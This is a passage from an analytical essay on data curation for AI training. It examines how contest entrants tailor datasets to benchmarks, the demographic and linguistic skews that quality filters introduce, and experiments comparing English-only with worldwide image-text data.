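The team converts 10 million web documents and thousands of benchmark questions, mostly from the benchmarks' training sets, into vectors. It then ranks the documents by their similarity to each question and scores each document by its best rank. A document about photosynthesis can score well because it resembles a single biology question, even if it is unrelated to the other tests. The team trains a fastText classifier to recognise the top tenth and uses it to rate the rest of the pool. Scoring documents by their best rank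 worked much better than scoring them by their average similarity to all the questions (62.2% against 58.2% on ten standard tests).

The team tried two sets of targets. One was the ten standard tests, including MMLU, and the other was 39 different tests from DataComp-LM's suite. The results below are for 7-billion-parameter models trained on 1.4 trillion tokens.

| Filter | Ten standard tests | 39 other tests |
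|---|---|---|
| DataComp-LM's winning baseline | 64.8 | 46.3 |
| Targets the 39 other tests | 65.0 | 46.4 |
| Targets the ten standard tests | 66.5 | 44.2 |

The filter that targeted the ten tests scored best of the three on those tests and worst on everything else, which the Apple team calls an example of Goodhart's law. The two-point loss may exaggerate the damage, because one competing filter targeted the 39 tests directly and DataComp-LM's team had used scores from the same suite to help develop the other. More encouragingly, the filter that targeted the 39 tests did as well as DataComp-LM's on the ten tests it had not targeted.

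The damage was much greater when the team targeted a single test. In smaller training runs, the model trained on data chosen for PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, had the best PIQA score (82.6%) but got only 27.0% on MMLU, where guessing gives 25%. Its average over the ten tests was 53.5%, below the 56.0% reached with unfiltered data. Targeting all ten tests together gave an average of 62.3%.

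The experiments also show that a ban on using test items does little to prevent tailoring. The Apple team's average was 62.4% when it targeted the actual test questions and 62.3% when it targeted questions from the training sets. If the same holds for images, an entrant who obeys DataComp's ban on test images will score almost as high as one who breaks it.

Filters with similar scores can also select quite different data. DataComp-LM's filter and the one that targeted the 39 tests had nearly identical results in both columns, but only 32% of the documents in their top tenth were the same.

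### How one benchmark decided DCVLR

In DCVLR, the 2025 contest on visual reasoning, a single benchmark made up almost half of the score. The organisers tested entries on ten benchmarks and gave every question equal weight. Of the 16,640 questions, 7,913 came from LiveXivTQA, a benchmark on the contents of scientific papers. Entrants knew about this benchmark while preparing their data.

*Data-Efficient Curation for Multimodal Reasoning under Fixed Training Protocols* (Shin, Buriek and colleagues, 2026) describes the winning entry, by a team led from the University of Hawaii. The team submitted only 1,000 examples, most of them from Walton, one of the datasets the organisers had offered as a starting point. They chose Walton because it suited the model and the questions about academic papers. In the model's vector space, Walton was closer to LiveXivTQA than the other two datasets they compared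 were. The last column of the table is calculated from their results.

| Benchmark | Questions | Accuracy before training | Accuracy after training | Effect on the score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveXivTQA (scientific papers) | 7,913 | 56.8% | 74.5% | +8.4 |
| OlympiadBench (competition problems) | 5,929 | 13.4% | 11.7% | −0.6 |
| Six physics sets | 1,297 | 9.5% | 9.5% | 0.0 |
| VMCBench (general visual questions) | 1,000 | 79.8% | 78.2% | −0.1 |
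| Omni3DBench (spatial reasoning) | 501 | 34.8% | 32.6% | −0.1 |
| All | 16,640 | 38.4% | 46.0% | +7.6 |

LiveXivTQA contributed more than the entire gain, which means the other benchmarks together lowered the score. If all ten benchmarks had counted equally, the improvement would have been 1.3 points instead of 7.6. The organisers revealed the physics sets and Omni3DBench only at the final evaluation, and the winning data did not help on them overall.

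Shin and colleagues later ran experiments to find the source of the gain. Training on a random 1,000 examples from Walton gave an average score of 47.5% over five runs, slightly better than the winning entry. Choosing examples of moderate difficulty, which the original model got right at most 8 times out of 16, raised the average to 49.1%. The team stresses that about two thirds of this further gain came from OlympiadBench, so LiveXivTQA's weight does not explain everything. That is true of the last 1.6 points, but choosing the source mattered far more than choosing examples within it. Training on random Walton examples raised the average by 9.1 points over no training, and LiveXivTQA accounts for all of that gain.

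The difficulty filter also raised the OlympiadBench score to 14.4%, above the original model's score, so specialising in another benchmark didn't have to lower it.

Variety did little to raise scores in these experiments. The team tried balancing the examples across clusters and subjects, and some versions beat a random sample, but none beat the difficulty filter. With another source dataset, they removed geometry, biology and statistics and scored 45.3%, the same as with balanced clusters. Most of these comparisons rest on one run or a few, so small differences are weak evidence.

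The contest could have had a different winner. According to NeurIPS' original description, the organisers planned to provide a pool of a million image-text pairs and rank entries on VMCBench alone, using a model called Molmo. The model they eventually used scored slightly worse on VMCBench after training on the winning data than it did without any training. The results with Molmo might have been different, but under the original plan the winners would have had no reason to choose Walton for its closeness to LiveXivTQA.

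### The nanochat leaderboard and its change of dataset

Andrej Karpathy's nanochat project also measures models by DataComp-LM's CORE score. Contributors compete to train a language model that beats GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, in the shortest time on a machine with eight H100 chips. They can change the training code as well as the data, so the contest doesn't test data curation alone. nanochat's *Leaderboard* lists GPT-2's CORE score as 0.2565 and its original training time as 168 hours.

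By February 2026, nanochat needed 2.76 hours. Karpathy had tried several times to replace its dataset, FineWeb-Edu, including with data from DataComp-LM, and every replacement had made the results worse. In March, a contributor suggested ClimbMix, a dataset from the chip company NVIDIA. The time fell to 2.02 hours. (An AI agent's improvements to the training soon brought it down to 1.80.)

Diao, Yang and colleagues (2025) explain the method behind ClimbMix in *CLIMB*. They grouped web text into about twenty clusters by topic and searched for the best proportions. In their main experiments, they trained 112 small models on different mixtures and used a second program to predict which mixtures were worth trying next. They judged each mixture by its results on PIQA, ARC-Easy (school science) and HellaSwag (choosing the sensible continuation of a short text). All three tests also count towards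 CORE.

This raises the suspicion that ClimbMix was made to score well on the metric. Blockchain.News' *Karpathy’s Nanochat Hits 2-Hour GPT-2 Training on 8x H100* (2026) reports that Karpathy was slightly suspicious of a Goodhart effect but found the NVIDIA paper reassuring.

In their main experiments, Diao and colleagues compared their mixture with a random one, using models with about a billion parameters. Their mixture raised accuracy by an average of 2.5 points on the three target tests and 2.4 points on three others. This is somewhat reassuring, because a mixture that merely suited the quirks of its target tests should have shown a larger gap between the two gains. However, the other three tests also measure science knowledge and common sense, and one is the harder half of ARC, so this is not very strong evidence of broad ability.

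The proportions in the final dataset are far from those of the text it came from. The project's web page, NVIDIA's *CLIMB*, lists them for each cluster:

| Main topics of the cluster | Share of available text | Share of the mixture |
|---|---|---|
| Technology, mathematics, legal content | 6.7% | 28.0% |
| Genetics, robotics, healthcare | 6.1% | 20.5% |
| Chemistry, insects, gardening | 5.5% | 16.1% |
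| Public safety, political history, social justice | 6.8% | 0.5% |
| Film, comics, literature | 3.0% | 0.2% |
| Music | 1.3% | 0.2% |

Three clusters with 18% of the original text make up 65% of the mixture, while film and political history shrink to about a fourteenth of their original share. That is roughly what one would expect from a search that rewards school science and physical common sense. The resulting models may still answer questions about film well enough, since ClimbMix has 400 billion tokens and even 0.2% of that is over 800 million. If they didn't, the three target tests probably wouldn't show it.

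nanochat has a second check besides CORE, the validation loss, which measures how well the model predicts text it has not seen. Karpathy calls it smoother and less noisy than CORE. Unfortunately, this text comes from the training dataset, so a change of dataset makes the old and new losses incomparable. The check therefore works for most changes to the training but fails when someone changes the data.

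The CORE result was also very close. Karpathy trained the ClimbMix model seven times, and three of the models failed to beat GPT-2. The average was 0.2571, just above GPT-2's score, but without the best run it would have been 0.2554, just below. Later improvements to the training raised the average to 0.2690, so the result no longer depended on one lucky run.

Karpathy also rejects changes that seem too esoteric or that wouldn't carry over to models of other sizes. An automatic ranking has no one to reject a trick that works only on the leaderboard.

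### Is matching the data to the tests a fault?

Entrants can reply that they followed the rules and that their models gained real skills. An engineer building a model for a hospital should look for medical data.

The Apple team goes further and argues that every filter has a target, stated or not, because without one there is no way to decide whether a mathematical proof is better training data than a poem or a news article. DataComp-LM's filter has no explicit list of target tests, but its developers also used benchmark scores to choose its definition of "good" text. On this view, benchmark-targeted ranking is a more direct and honest version of common practice.

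This is a good argument against the idea of neutral quality, and the hospital example is hard to fault. The argument is less convincing for a general-purpose dataset, because benchmarks are a poor guide to what people will use it for. Digit recognition makes up a nineteenth of DataComp's score. It seems unlikely that anyone training a general image model would care about it that much, or would accept slightly worse results on most other tasks to improve it. The ByteDance team followed the organisers' weights, so if those weights are wrong, the organisers are more to blame than the entrants.

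The argument is also stronger when there are many targets. The Apple team added its 39 tests one at a time and measured performance on the ten it was not targeting. Performance did not improve between one target and five, but it rose steadily as more were added after that. Tailoring to a large and varied set of tests may therefore do little harm to other skills of the same general kind. It can't be expected to help with safety or with languages that none of the tests cover.

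### Who publishes and who doesn't

It is hard to know how typical these cases are, because only eight of the 59 teams that registered for DCVLR, according to Oumi, appear in the final ranking. Shin and colleagues summarise the methods of the top seven from public descriptions. Five of these teams, but not the winners, took explicit steps to keep their data varied, such as balancing subjects. Seven teams are too few to show whether variety helped or hurt, especially since they also differed in their sources and methods.

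Teams that do well have more reason to write a paper, so published papers probably overrepresent successful methods. It is less clear whether they also overstate tailoring, because teams that tailored less may have scored lower and published nothing, while others may have tailored more and chosen not to report it.

The papers also report much more about scores than about what the filters discarded. Yu and colleagues tried many rules that they eventually dropped, judging each by its effect on accuracy. To compare their dataset with DataComp's best baseline, they looked at random samples of the images found in only one of the two. They noticed that theirs had fewer pictures of text, and wrote that the differences were hard to assess by eye. They did not count how many pictures from each country or of each group of people their filter had removed.

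## Audits of what the filters remove

Outside researchers have counted some of what the filters remove. They run a filter over a set of items, label the items by group and compare the groups' pass rates. If a filter keeps 250 out of 1,000 photos labelled as showing women, that group's pass rate is 25%. Such an audit is fairly cheap because it needs no training run. Labelling is the hard part, because web data rarely record who wrote a text or who appears in a picture.

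### The CLIP score on DataComp's pool

Hong, Kohno and colleagues (2024), in *Who's in and who's out?*, audited CLIP score filtering, one of the two filters in DataComp's best baseline. They took the smallest pool, with 12.8 million pairs, and kept the 3.84 million (30%) that scored highest on OpenAI's larger CLIP model, as DataComp's organisers had done.

Pass rates differed greatly by language. In a random sample of 100,000 captions, 35.5% were in English, and 48% of those passed. Since about 30% of all pairs pass, the rate for the other captions must be about 20%, and the share of English must rise from 35.5% to about 57%. This is not surprising, because OpenAI trained CLIP on English captions. Spanish, Dutch, French, Catalan, German and Portuguese were among the languages with the next highest pass rates. DataComp's best baseline has a much bigger language gap, because the other half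 of its filter drops every caption that isn't in English.

Web domains showed a similar pattern. Among country-code domains such as .uk, those with the highest pass rates mostly belonged to Western countries and those with the lowest mostly to non-Western ones. News sites from the United States and Britain also passed more often than those from elsewhere. When Hong and colleagues looked only at English captions, the gaps shrank and some non-Western regions had high pass rates, although many still had low ones. Language therefore seems to explain only part of the regional gap.

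They also searched the captions for 22 patterns of identity words, excluding "black" and "white" because these mostly described clothes. Captions with words such as "gay", "lesbian", "bisexual" or "transgender" passed less often than captions with other identity words. Captions with "woman" or "women" passed at 61%, twice the overall rate, perhaps because they are in English and name something visible. Some gaps followed stereotypes. Captions with "technology" or "career" passed more often if they also had a word for men, as did captions with "queen" or "valentines" if they also had a word for women.

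The team ran Amazon Rekognition, a commercial image analysis service, on 100,000 images. It found faces in about 18,000 of them, and the team analysed the roughly 11,000 that had exactly one face. Male-labelled faces outnumbered female-labelled faces by 42.1% before filtering and by 63.9% after.

### Exclusion amplification

Hong and colleagues use the term exclusion amplification for cases where a group that is already underrepresented in the pool also has a lower pass rate, so that filtering makes its share smaller still. For two groups A and B, the arithmetic is

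ratio of A to B after filtering = ratio before × (pass rate of A / pass rate of B)

Filtering raised the ratio of male-labelled to female-labelled faces from 1.421 to 1.639, so male-labelled faces passed about 15% more often. The reported gap of 3.8 percentage points then implies pass rates of about 29% and 25%. This modest gap added almost 22 points to the male surplus, and a second filter with the same skew would compound the effect, raising the surplus to about 89%.

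Which gender label had the higher pass rate depended on age. Female-labelled faces passed more often among the youngest faces, and male-labelled faces passed more often above the age of 20. This still fits the definition, because the group that passed more often was the more common one in both cases. Languages fit it too, since languages that were more common in the pool tended to have higher pass rates.

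The results for race do not fit the pattern of exclusion amplification. The team labelled each face's race by comparing its CLIP vector with those of 597 people who had stated their own race and gender for a research database, then using the most common label among the closest matches. Black-labelled faces had the highest pass rate, followed by Latino-labelled, White-labelled and Asian-labelled ones. A filter that simply favoured the largest group would have passed White-labelled faces most often, since they made up 66.8% of the total. Exclusion amplification therefore describes several of the comparisons well but is not a general rule about CLIP scores.

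| Groups compared | Source of the labels | Pass rates |
|---|---|---|
| English and other captions | Language detector | 48% and about 20% |
| Male and female faces | Amazon Rekognition | about 29% and 25% |
| Male and female faces | Similarity to reference photos | 28% and 25% |
| Black men and Black women | Similarity to reference photos | 35% and 29% |

(The figures with "about" are calculated from the team's other results.)

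### Word lists and the first quality classifiers

Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) audited C4, a widely used dataset of English web text, in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*. One of C4's rules deletes every document that contains any word from a list of "bad" words, originally compiled for a search engine's autocomplete. The rule deleted 42% of documents labelled as African American English and 32% of those labelled as Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2% of those labelled as White-aligned English. It was also a poor detector of obscenity, since only 31% of a sample of deleted documents fell into clusters that were largely sexual. Others were about medicine, law or politics.

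In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) retested C4's list along with three other filters for toxic or sexual text. They used only sentences that at least one of the four had flagged, so their rates are much higher than for ordinary text. C4's list flagged 76.8% of the sentences that mentioned transgender people and 48.5% of those that mentioned cisgender people (people who are not transgender). For women and men, the figures were 61.4% and 47.3%. A list of slurs flagged a slightly smaller share of the transgender mentions than of the cisgender ones. Two student annotators would have kept 88.5% of the flagged content they read, though the team had chosen many of the sentences because the filters disagreed on them.

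Quality classifiers have subtler biases. For *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (2022), Gururangan, Card and colleagues rebuilt the classifier used to filter GPT-3's training data, which OpenAI had trained to tell books, Wikipedia and popular web pages from ordinary web text. They ran it on 910,000 articles from American high school newspapers and compared the average scores of 968 schools. Schools in richer, more urban and better educated areas scored higher, but each effect was small. A doubling of local home values was associated with an average quality score one percentage point higher. Together, the school and neighbourhood factors explained 14% of the variation between schools.

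Topic had much larger effects. Among opinion pieces, those about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 points higher than those about food. The scores also had little to do with quality in the usual sense. News from unreliable outlets scored as high as news from reliable ones, and Pulitzer-winning poetry and plays scored lower than fan fiction. The classifier seems to have measured resemblance to certain kinds of writing, which some communities produce more of than others.

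Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024), in *AboutMe*, found something similar on a much larger scale. They collected 10.3 million websites with an "about" page and used those pages to work out the creators' interests, occupations and locations. They ran ten filters on another page from each site. Removing the tenth of pages that a GPT-3-style classifier scored lowest eliminated 33% of home inspectors' pages, while keeping only the top tenth retained 38% of news correspondents' pages.

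Region mattered most for the language detectors, which check whether a page is in English. One detector removed pages from Eastern Asia 2.4 times as often as pages from Northern Europe, partly because it misjudged English text full of foreign names and partly because some pages did mix languages. Lucy and colleagues still found that Asian pages had the lowest scores from all four detectors after controlling for topic and length.

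Some of their results were unexpected. Individuals' pages were kept more often than organisations' pages, and a country's wealth had no significant relationship with its scores. Pages by people in less prestigious jobs did score slightly lower on the quality classifiers. Hong and colleagues found a slight opposite effect for CLIP scores, where captions that named prestigious jobs passed less often. I wouldn't draw general conclusions from either effect because both are so small.

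### The DataComp-LM and FineWeb-Edu classifiers

None of these audits tested the quality classifiers behind DataComp-LM's baseline dataset and FineWeb-Edu, the part of the web dataset FineWeb that a classifier rated as educational. Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) studied both datasets and several others in *Data Caricatures*. They used an automatic labelling model to estimate how many documents were in African American Language, their term for the varieties of English that many African Americans speak.

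| Dataset | Share of documents labelled as African American Language |
|---|---|
| RedPajama-v2 (lightly filtered) | 0.18% |
| C4 without the word list | 0.11% |
| C4 | 0.07% |
| FineWeb | 0.03% |
| DataComp-LM's baseline dataset | 0.01% |
| FineWeb-Edu | 0.0009% |

Most of these datasets come from different crawls, so their filters may not be the only reason for the differences. FineWeb and FineWeb-Edu are easier to compare because FineWeb-Edu is drawn from FineWeb, and the share fell by a factor of about thirty from FineWeb to FineWeb-Edu. A classifier that looks for educational text will drop most everyday speech in any dialect, but it should not drop one dialect at a much higher rate than the rest unless the documents labelled as that dialect were also less educational.

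Deas and colleagues also tested 16 language, toxicity and quality filters on equal numbers of web texts labelled as African American Language and as White Mainstream English. Thirteen of the 16 gave lower average scores to the African American Language texts. Surprisingly, two of the three exceptions used Wikipedia as an example of good writing. The count of 13 out of 16 describes filters in general rather than any one filter, so the drop from FineWeb to FineWeb-Edu is more specific evidence.

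Two other papers suggest how such gaps could arise without any direct preference for a group. *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?* (2026) shows that rewording a text in the style of Wikipedia can raise its educational score. In *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025), a classifier gave higher scores to short texts because its examples of good text happened to be short, and the effect disappeared once the researchers matched the lengths. Length could matter in the dialect test as well, since the African American texts were on average only about two thirds as long as the others. (GPT-3's classifier favoured long texts, so the direction depends on the filter.)

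### How reliable are the labels?

Nearly all of these group labels are imputed, meaning guessed by a program or a word search. Deas and colleagues asked three native speakers of African American Language to check texts from C4. The annotators found features of the dialect in 44.7% of the texts to which the labelling model gave a probability between 0.5 and 0.6. The labels were least accurate where the model gave a probability of at least 0.9, and there the annotators found such features in only 23.0% of texts. Many of the mislabelled documents were lists of search terms and names of artists such as Lil Wayne.

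Dodge and colleagues used the same labelling model, so some of the deleted text they counted as African American English was probably spam. The word list may still remove the dialect unfairly, but 42% isn't a reliable estimate of how often it does.

The face labels have other problems. Rekognition offers only two genders and judges them by appearance, though the second method agreed with it on gender for 95.4% of faces. For race, the second method was right for 90.6% of held-out photos from the research database but for only 65% of those showing Latina women, and web photos are presumably harder to label. The second method also relies on CLIP vectors, as the filter does. Hong and colleagues therefore interpret these labels as showing how CLIP groups faces, not as facts about the people shown.

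Random errors in the group labels mix the two groups together and make the measured gap between them smaller than the real one. Errors that depend on something the filter also responds to, such as spam, can create a gap where there is none.

### Do the captions differ in quality?

Even with perfect labels, a gap in pass rates between groups could arise without any bias in the filter. Some groups may appear more often on websites with careless captions, which are supposed to get low CLIP scores. In the DataComp audit, stock photo sites had the highest pass rate of any website category, 20 points above the next. These sites have a good reason to describe their pictures accurately, because customers find them by searching. Images of a group that appears less often in stock photos would then pass less often, even if the filter judged every caption correctly.

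In the audit, captions with LGBTQ+ keywords passed the filter less often than captions that mention religion and ethnicity. A caption that mentions someone's sexuality often describes something the photo doesn't show, which may lower its score. But the same could be true of a caption that mentions someone's religion or nationality, so this doesn't seem to fully explain the difference.

Hong and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't shown that group membership causes exclusion, and say checking caption practices across the whole pool is infeasible. But a sample would be enough. If people rated the accuracy of a few hundred captions per group, researchers could compare how often the accurate ones pass the filter. A large gap between groups would be much harder to justify.

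### Does a lower pass rate matter?

A lower pass rate also doesn't prove that the trained model will be worse for the group. The filter may have removed the group's least useful examples, and because the contest fixes the training budget, the model sees the remaining ones more often. Sabolčec, Messmer and colleagues (2026), in *Adapting English Quality Classifiers for Multilingual LLM Pretraining Data Selection*, extended the DataComp-LM and FineWeb-Edu classifiers to over 100 languages and found no harm on tests of regional and cultural knowledge. However, they kept the top tenth of each language separately, so English could not displace other languages. Their result suggests that strict filtering can preserve coverage when each language's share is protected, but it provides little evidence about filters that let the shares shift.

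The auditors reply that representation matters in itself. Hong and colleagues regard unequal filtering as a representational harm, a harm in how a group is portrayed or left out, and argue that disparities are worth exposing whatever their cause. Developers have used CLIP-filtered datasets to train image generators with tens of millions of users. What such a generator draws when asked for "a family" depends on its training data, and no accuracy test would detect a problem with how the drawing represents families.

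I find this more convincing as a reason to publish pass rates than as a reason to equalise them, because additional data about a group can be bad data. Annotators judged that 28.9% of the African American Language texts remaining in C4 were inappropriate for a model to generate and that 24.5% reinforced stereotypes. Lucy and colleagues add that some website creators would rather not have their work in a training set.

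### Did competition cause the skew?

Competition can't be the original cause of these skews, because the filters came before the contests. LAION was already filtering its datasets by CLIP score before DataComp existed, and C4's word list and GPT-3's classifier are older still. The word list was meant to remove offensive language, not to raise scores.

Ranking filters by benchmark scores may have helped to preserve these gaps. LAION's developers had chosen their threshold by its effect on the trained model, and DataComp then compared filtering by CLIP score with other filters and found that it did well. The ranking gave no one a reason to correct the gaps. The ByteDance team kept its English-only rule because it raised the score. Deas and colleagues suspect that benchmarks have the same effect on text, because tests built from video captions and academic exams are unlikely to contain African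 American Language. This is plausible, but they didn't test it by comparing filters tuned to different benchmarks.

Some evidence also suggests that selecting filters by benchmark score could make a skew worse. DataComp-LM rejected Wikipedia as its model of good text because using it led to lower scores, while two of the few filters that did not penalise African American Language used Wikipedia. This evidence is weak because those two filters may not be the ones DataComp-LM tested, and GPT-3's classifier, which also used Wikipedia, had skews of its own.

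Auditing many entries from the same pool would be a better way to test whether those with higher leaderboard scores also have larger gaps. Hong and colleagues couldn't test this because they audited only one filter at one threshold. They have published their code, and DataComp's pool and baselines are public, so the comparison would require no new training runs.

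## Training experiments on diversity and minority coverage

Pass rates show what a filter removes, but not whether the trained model gets worse at recognising the people and places whose data was removed. To find out, researchers train the same model on differently filtered data and run tests that count for little or nothing in the usual rankings.

"Diversity" has at least three meanings in this research: diversity of sources (data from many kinds of website), diversity of languages (captions or documents in many languages), and diversity of people (data representing people of different genders, ages, skin tones, incomes and home regions). A dataset can have one kind without another. Data from a million websites can all be in English, and a set of photos with Portuguese captions might show only middle-class homes in Lisbon. Many of the experiments also change one kind of diversity in the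 training data and test for another.

### English-only and worldwide image data

In *No Filter*, Pouget, Beyer and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2024) ran one of the clearest experiments of this type. They made three training sets from WebLI, Google's web dataset. The first had only image-text pairs with English captions, the second had pairs in all languages, and the third had the same images as the second with every caption machine-translated into English.

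They trained three models on each set, starting from different random seeds. All nine were SigLIP models, which are closely related to CLIP, and each processed 10 billion image-text pairs during training. Apart from the seeds, only the data differed, as in a data curation contest.

| Test | English only | Worldwide, original captions | Worldwide, translated captions |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 70.36% | 66.81% | 68.23% |
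| COCO, finding an image's caption | 59.28% | 55.81% | 54.00% |
| COCO, finding a caption's image | 42.91% | 38.09% | 37.78% |
| World landmarks | 43.84% | 46.18% | 49.46% |
| Dollar Street (household items) | 48.52% | 48.82% | 49.96% |
| GeoDE (everyday objects) | 91.82% | 92.00% | 92.84% |
| MaRVL (concepts chosen by speakers of five non-Western languages) | 68.30% | 69.09% | 69.96% |

The English-only models won on ImageNet and COCO, two of the most popular benchmarks, but lost on all four tests with images from around the world. The difference between English-only and translated worldwide data is statistically significant in every row. For example, an English-only model mistook the Milad Tower in Tehran for the CN Tower in Toronto, while a worldwide model identified it correctly.

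Apart from landmarks, the gains are only 1.0 to 1.7 points. Without translation, they nearly disappear on Dollar Street and GeoDE. This may be partly because the labels in these tests are in English, which puts a model trained on many languages at a disadvantage.

To get around this problem, Pouget and colleagues also tested the image half of each model alone. They fitted a simple classifier to the image vectors of up to 25 photos per country and used it to predict the country of other photos. On GeoDE, it was right 23% of the time with the English-only models and about 37% with either kind of worldwide model. The English-only models had apparently learned much less about how places differ visually. Few users need a model to identify countries, so this result is better evidence of what the models learned than of how useful they are.

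The loss did not show up on Crossmodal-3600, a benchmark of images from 36 language regions with captions by native speakers. When the team used English captions or English translations, the three kinds of model did not differ significantly. The team suspects that tourists took most of the photos from non-Western countries. Of the 100 images from the Arab world, 12 show cars.

The team also tested whether the result holds after quality filtering, since contest entrants nearly always use a quality filter. They filtered out about 60% of the data, then trained one model on English pairs and one on translated worldwide pairs, with a budget of 1 billion pairs. The worldwide model still did better on landmarks (30.7% against 28.2%) and Dollar Street (48.3% against 46.1%), but the two models tied on GeoDE. Its deficit on ImageNet shrank to 0.6 points.

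### Rich and poor households

Dollar Street records each household's income, so researchers can use it to compare accuracy across income groups. The English-only models recognised 62.4% of items from the richest households and 29.9% of items from the poorest, a gap of 32.5 points. For models trained on translated worldwide data, the gap was 27.4 points. Pouget and colleagues had filtered only by caption language, yet this affected how well the models worked for people with different incomes. One likely reason is that many of the poorest households are in countries where people write few captions in English.

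Training on worldwide data improved accuracy on images from Africa and South America but reduced it on images from North America and Europe.

DataComp reports a related pattern in its own models: those with higher average accuracy on Dollar Street had a larger gap between the average and the worst-off income group. GeoDE showed no such trend, and accuracy there rose in all six regions as the models and datasets grew. This difference is a reason not to treat the two tests as interchangeable measures of diversity, since gains in every region may still favour the richer households within it.

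The accuracy gap can grow even when the model improves for poor households. If average accuracy rises from 50% to 60% and the poorest group's accuracy rises from 40% to 45%, the gap grows from 10 points to 15. DataComp scores the worst group's accuracy rather than the gap, so an entry with these gains would score higher.

Filtering may not be the cause of the growing gap either. *STAMP* (2026), which proposes a way to predict how well image models handle unfamiliar data, compares models with different architectures on Dollar Street. The better models scored higher on images from both rich and poor households, but the increase was larger for rich ones. The gap may therefore grow with almost any kind of progress in image recognition.

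An older result suggests the opposite. *Vision Models Are More Robust And Fair When Pretrained On Uncurated Images* (2022) compares models trained on unfiltered images, without captions or labels, with a conventionally trained baseline. The relative improvement over the baseline was 23% for low-income households and 21% for the African region, and it was smallest for rich households and for Europe and the Americas. This is only weak evidence about filtering, because the models differed from the baseline in training method as well as data. Relative improvements also look bigger when the baseline accuracy is low.

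### Separating the quality filter from the language filter

Many entries combine a language rule with a quality filter, so it is useful to know which one causes the harm. In *Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models*, Wang, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2025) compared three datasets of 5 billion image-text pairs each, drawn from a collection of 100 billion. They selected one with OpenAI's CLIP model, one with a classifier they trained to spot captions that don't match their images, and one by sampling English pairs at random.

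The dataset selected by CLIP did best on Western-oriented tests, but both filtered datasets did worse on other tests, especially those of cultural diversity. Because the baseline was also in English, dropping other languages can't be the only cause of the harm from the CLIP filter. DataComp's best baseline includes the same kind of CLIP filter, so this is probably the most direct evidence that such filters reduce what a model learns about less familiar places.

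The team also trained models on 10 billion and 100 billion unfiltered pairs, with the same amount of computing. The smaller dataset was a random tenth of the larger one, so its models saw each pair ten times as often. With the larger dataset, the largest model's ImageNet accuracy rose by only 0.7 points, while its accuracy at guessing which country Dollar Street photos came from rose from 40.9% to 46.3%. This suggests that repetition is a poor substitute for new examples when the content is rare. A strict filter in DataComp makes the opposite change, replacing different pairs with repeats.

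More data brought little or no improvement on some measures. Recognition of ordinary objects on Dollar Street improved by only 1.2 points. When the models had to match randomly chosen ImageNet pictures with either "male" or "female", they chose "male" about 85% of the time at both dataset sizes, so greater coverage of languages and places seems to do little about gender bias. Wang and colleagues also say that performance gaps between groups narrowed, but on Dollar Street the income gap fell by about a point for two model sizes and rose slightly for the third.

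A simpler intervention helped small languages. Seven of them, including Maori, Telugu and Swahili, together made up only 0.8% of the data. The team repeated examples in these languages until each made up 1%. Results improved for these languages and on the cultural tests, but worsened slightly for larger languages. Repeating these examples changed the data much less than the DataComp organisers' failed attempt to balance object categories, because the original mix still made up 93% of the training data.

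### When the leaderboard rewards diversity

A high score does not always require sacrificing diversity, though these experiments might suggest it does. In *Multilingual Diversity Improves Vision-Language Representations*, Nguyen, Wallingford and colleagues (2024) found a case where diversity raised the DataComp score, using the pool of 128 million pairs.

Their method has three steps:

1. Translate every caption in the pool into English.
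2. Score each image against its translated caption, using a CLIP-style model trained specifically for filtering.
3. Keep the pairs with the highest scores and train DataComp's standard model on them.

Translating captions before filtering matters because CLIP-style filters tend to favour English captions. After translation, pairs originally in other languages made up most of the top-scoring data.

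| Training data | Different pairs kept | ImageNet | GeoDE, worst region | Leaderboard score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English captions only | 16.0 million | 0.283 | 0.666 | 0.327 |
| Original captions, all languages | 25.6 million | 0.316 | 0.688 | 0.350 |
| Same images, captions translated after filtering | 25.6 million | 0.304 | 0.668 | 0.331 |
| Captions translated before filtering | 25.6 million | 0.329 | 0.709 | 0.359 |
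| Original and translated selections combined | 34.2 million | 0.329 | 0.720 | 0.364 |

Translating the captions after filtering lowered the score, so the gain depended on selecting different images, not only on having captions in a common language. Nguyen and colleagues also trained a simple classifier to tell whether an image originally had an English caption. It was right 67% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, so the two groups of images differ in content.

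In a separate comparison that kept the top 30% of pairs, translation improved results on 28 of the 38 tasks. Accuracy on GeoDE rose in every region, by 4.2 points on average and by 5.5 in Africa. The gain in Africa was surprising because few of the added captions were in African languages.

The improvement in the leaderboard score is modest. Given the variation between runs that the ByteDance team measured at this scale, the difference between two single runs would have a standard deviation of about 0.005. The gain from translation alone (0.009) is less than twice that standard deviation, and the gain from the combined selection (0.014) is nearly three times it. With ten times as much training, the original and translated captions tied at 0.414, and the combination scored 0.427.

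Entrants in DataComp's main track can't submit new captions, so the translated dataset would presumably belong in the Bring Your Own Data track.

The English-only row seems to contradict Pouget and colleagues, whose English-only models did best on ImageNet. The difference may be due to the amount of data. Only 16 million pairs were left, so the model saw each about eight times, whereas Google's English-only dataset was presumably far larger. If so, whether keeping other languages raises a contest score depends partly on how much good English data the pool contains. But an English-only rule helped the ByteDance team on the same DataComp pool, so the choice of filter probably matters too.

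### Recovering the standard scores

A developer might also keep the benefits of worldwide data and recover the lost points afterwards. Pouget and colleagues trained a model on translated worldwide data for five sixths of the usual time, then on English-only data for the last sixth. They compared this with mixing the two datasets from the start.

| Training | ImageNet | World landmarks |
|---|---|---|
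| English only | 70.4% | 43.8% |
| Worldwide, then English for the last sixth | 70.3% | 45.9% |
| Mixed, five parts English-only data to one part worldwide | 70.3% | 46.4% |
| Mixed, equal parts | 69.7% | 48.3% |
| Worldwide only | 68.2% | 49.5% |

The short English stage restored almost all of the ImageNet accuracy, but the model kept only a little over a third of its advantage on landmarks. Equal mixing kept about four fifths of that advantage and lowered ImageNet accuracy by 0.7 points. Models trained in the reverse order, starting on English data and switching to worldwide data for the last sixth of training, did less well, scoring 68.5% on ImageNet and 46.2% on landmarks.

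Standard scores and coverage therefore do conflict in these experiments, but much less than comparing the two extremes suggests. A DataComp entrant could imitate the mixture by repeating English pairs in the submitted list, but adding a second training stage would break the rules.

### Deduplication and diversity of people

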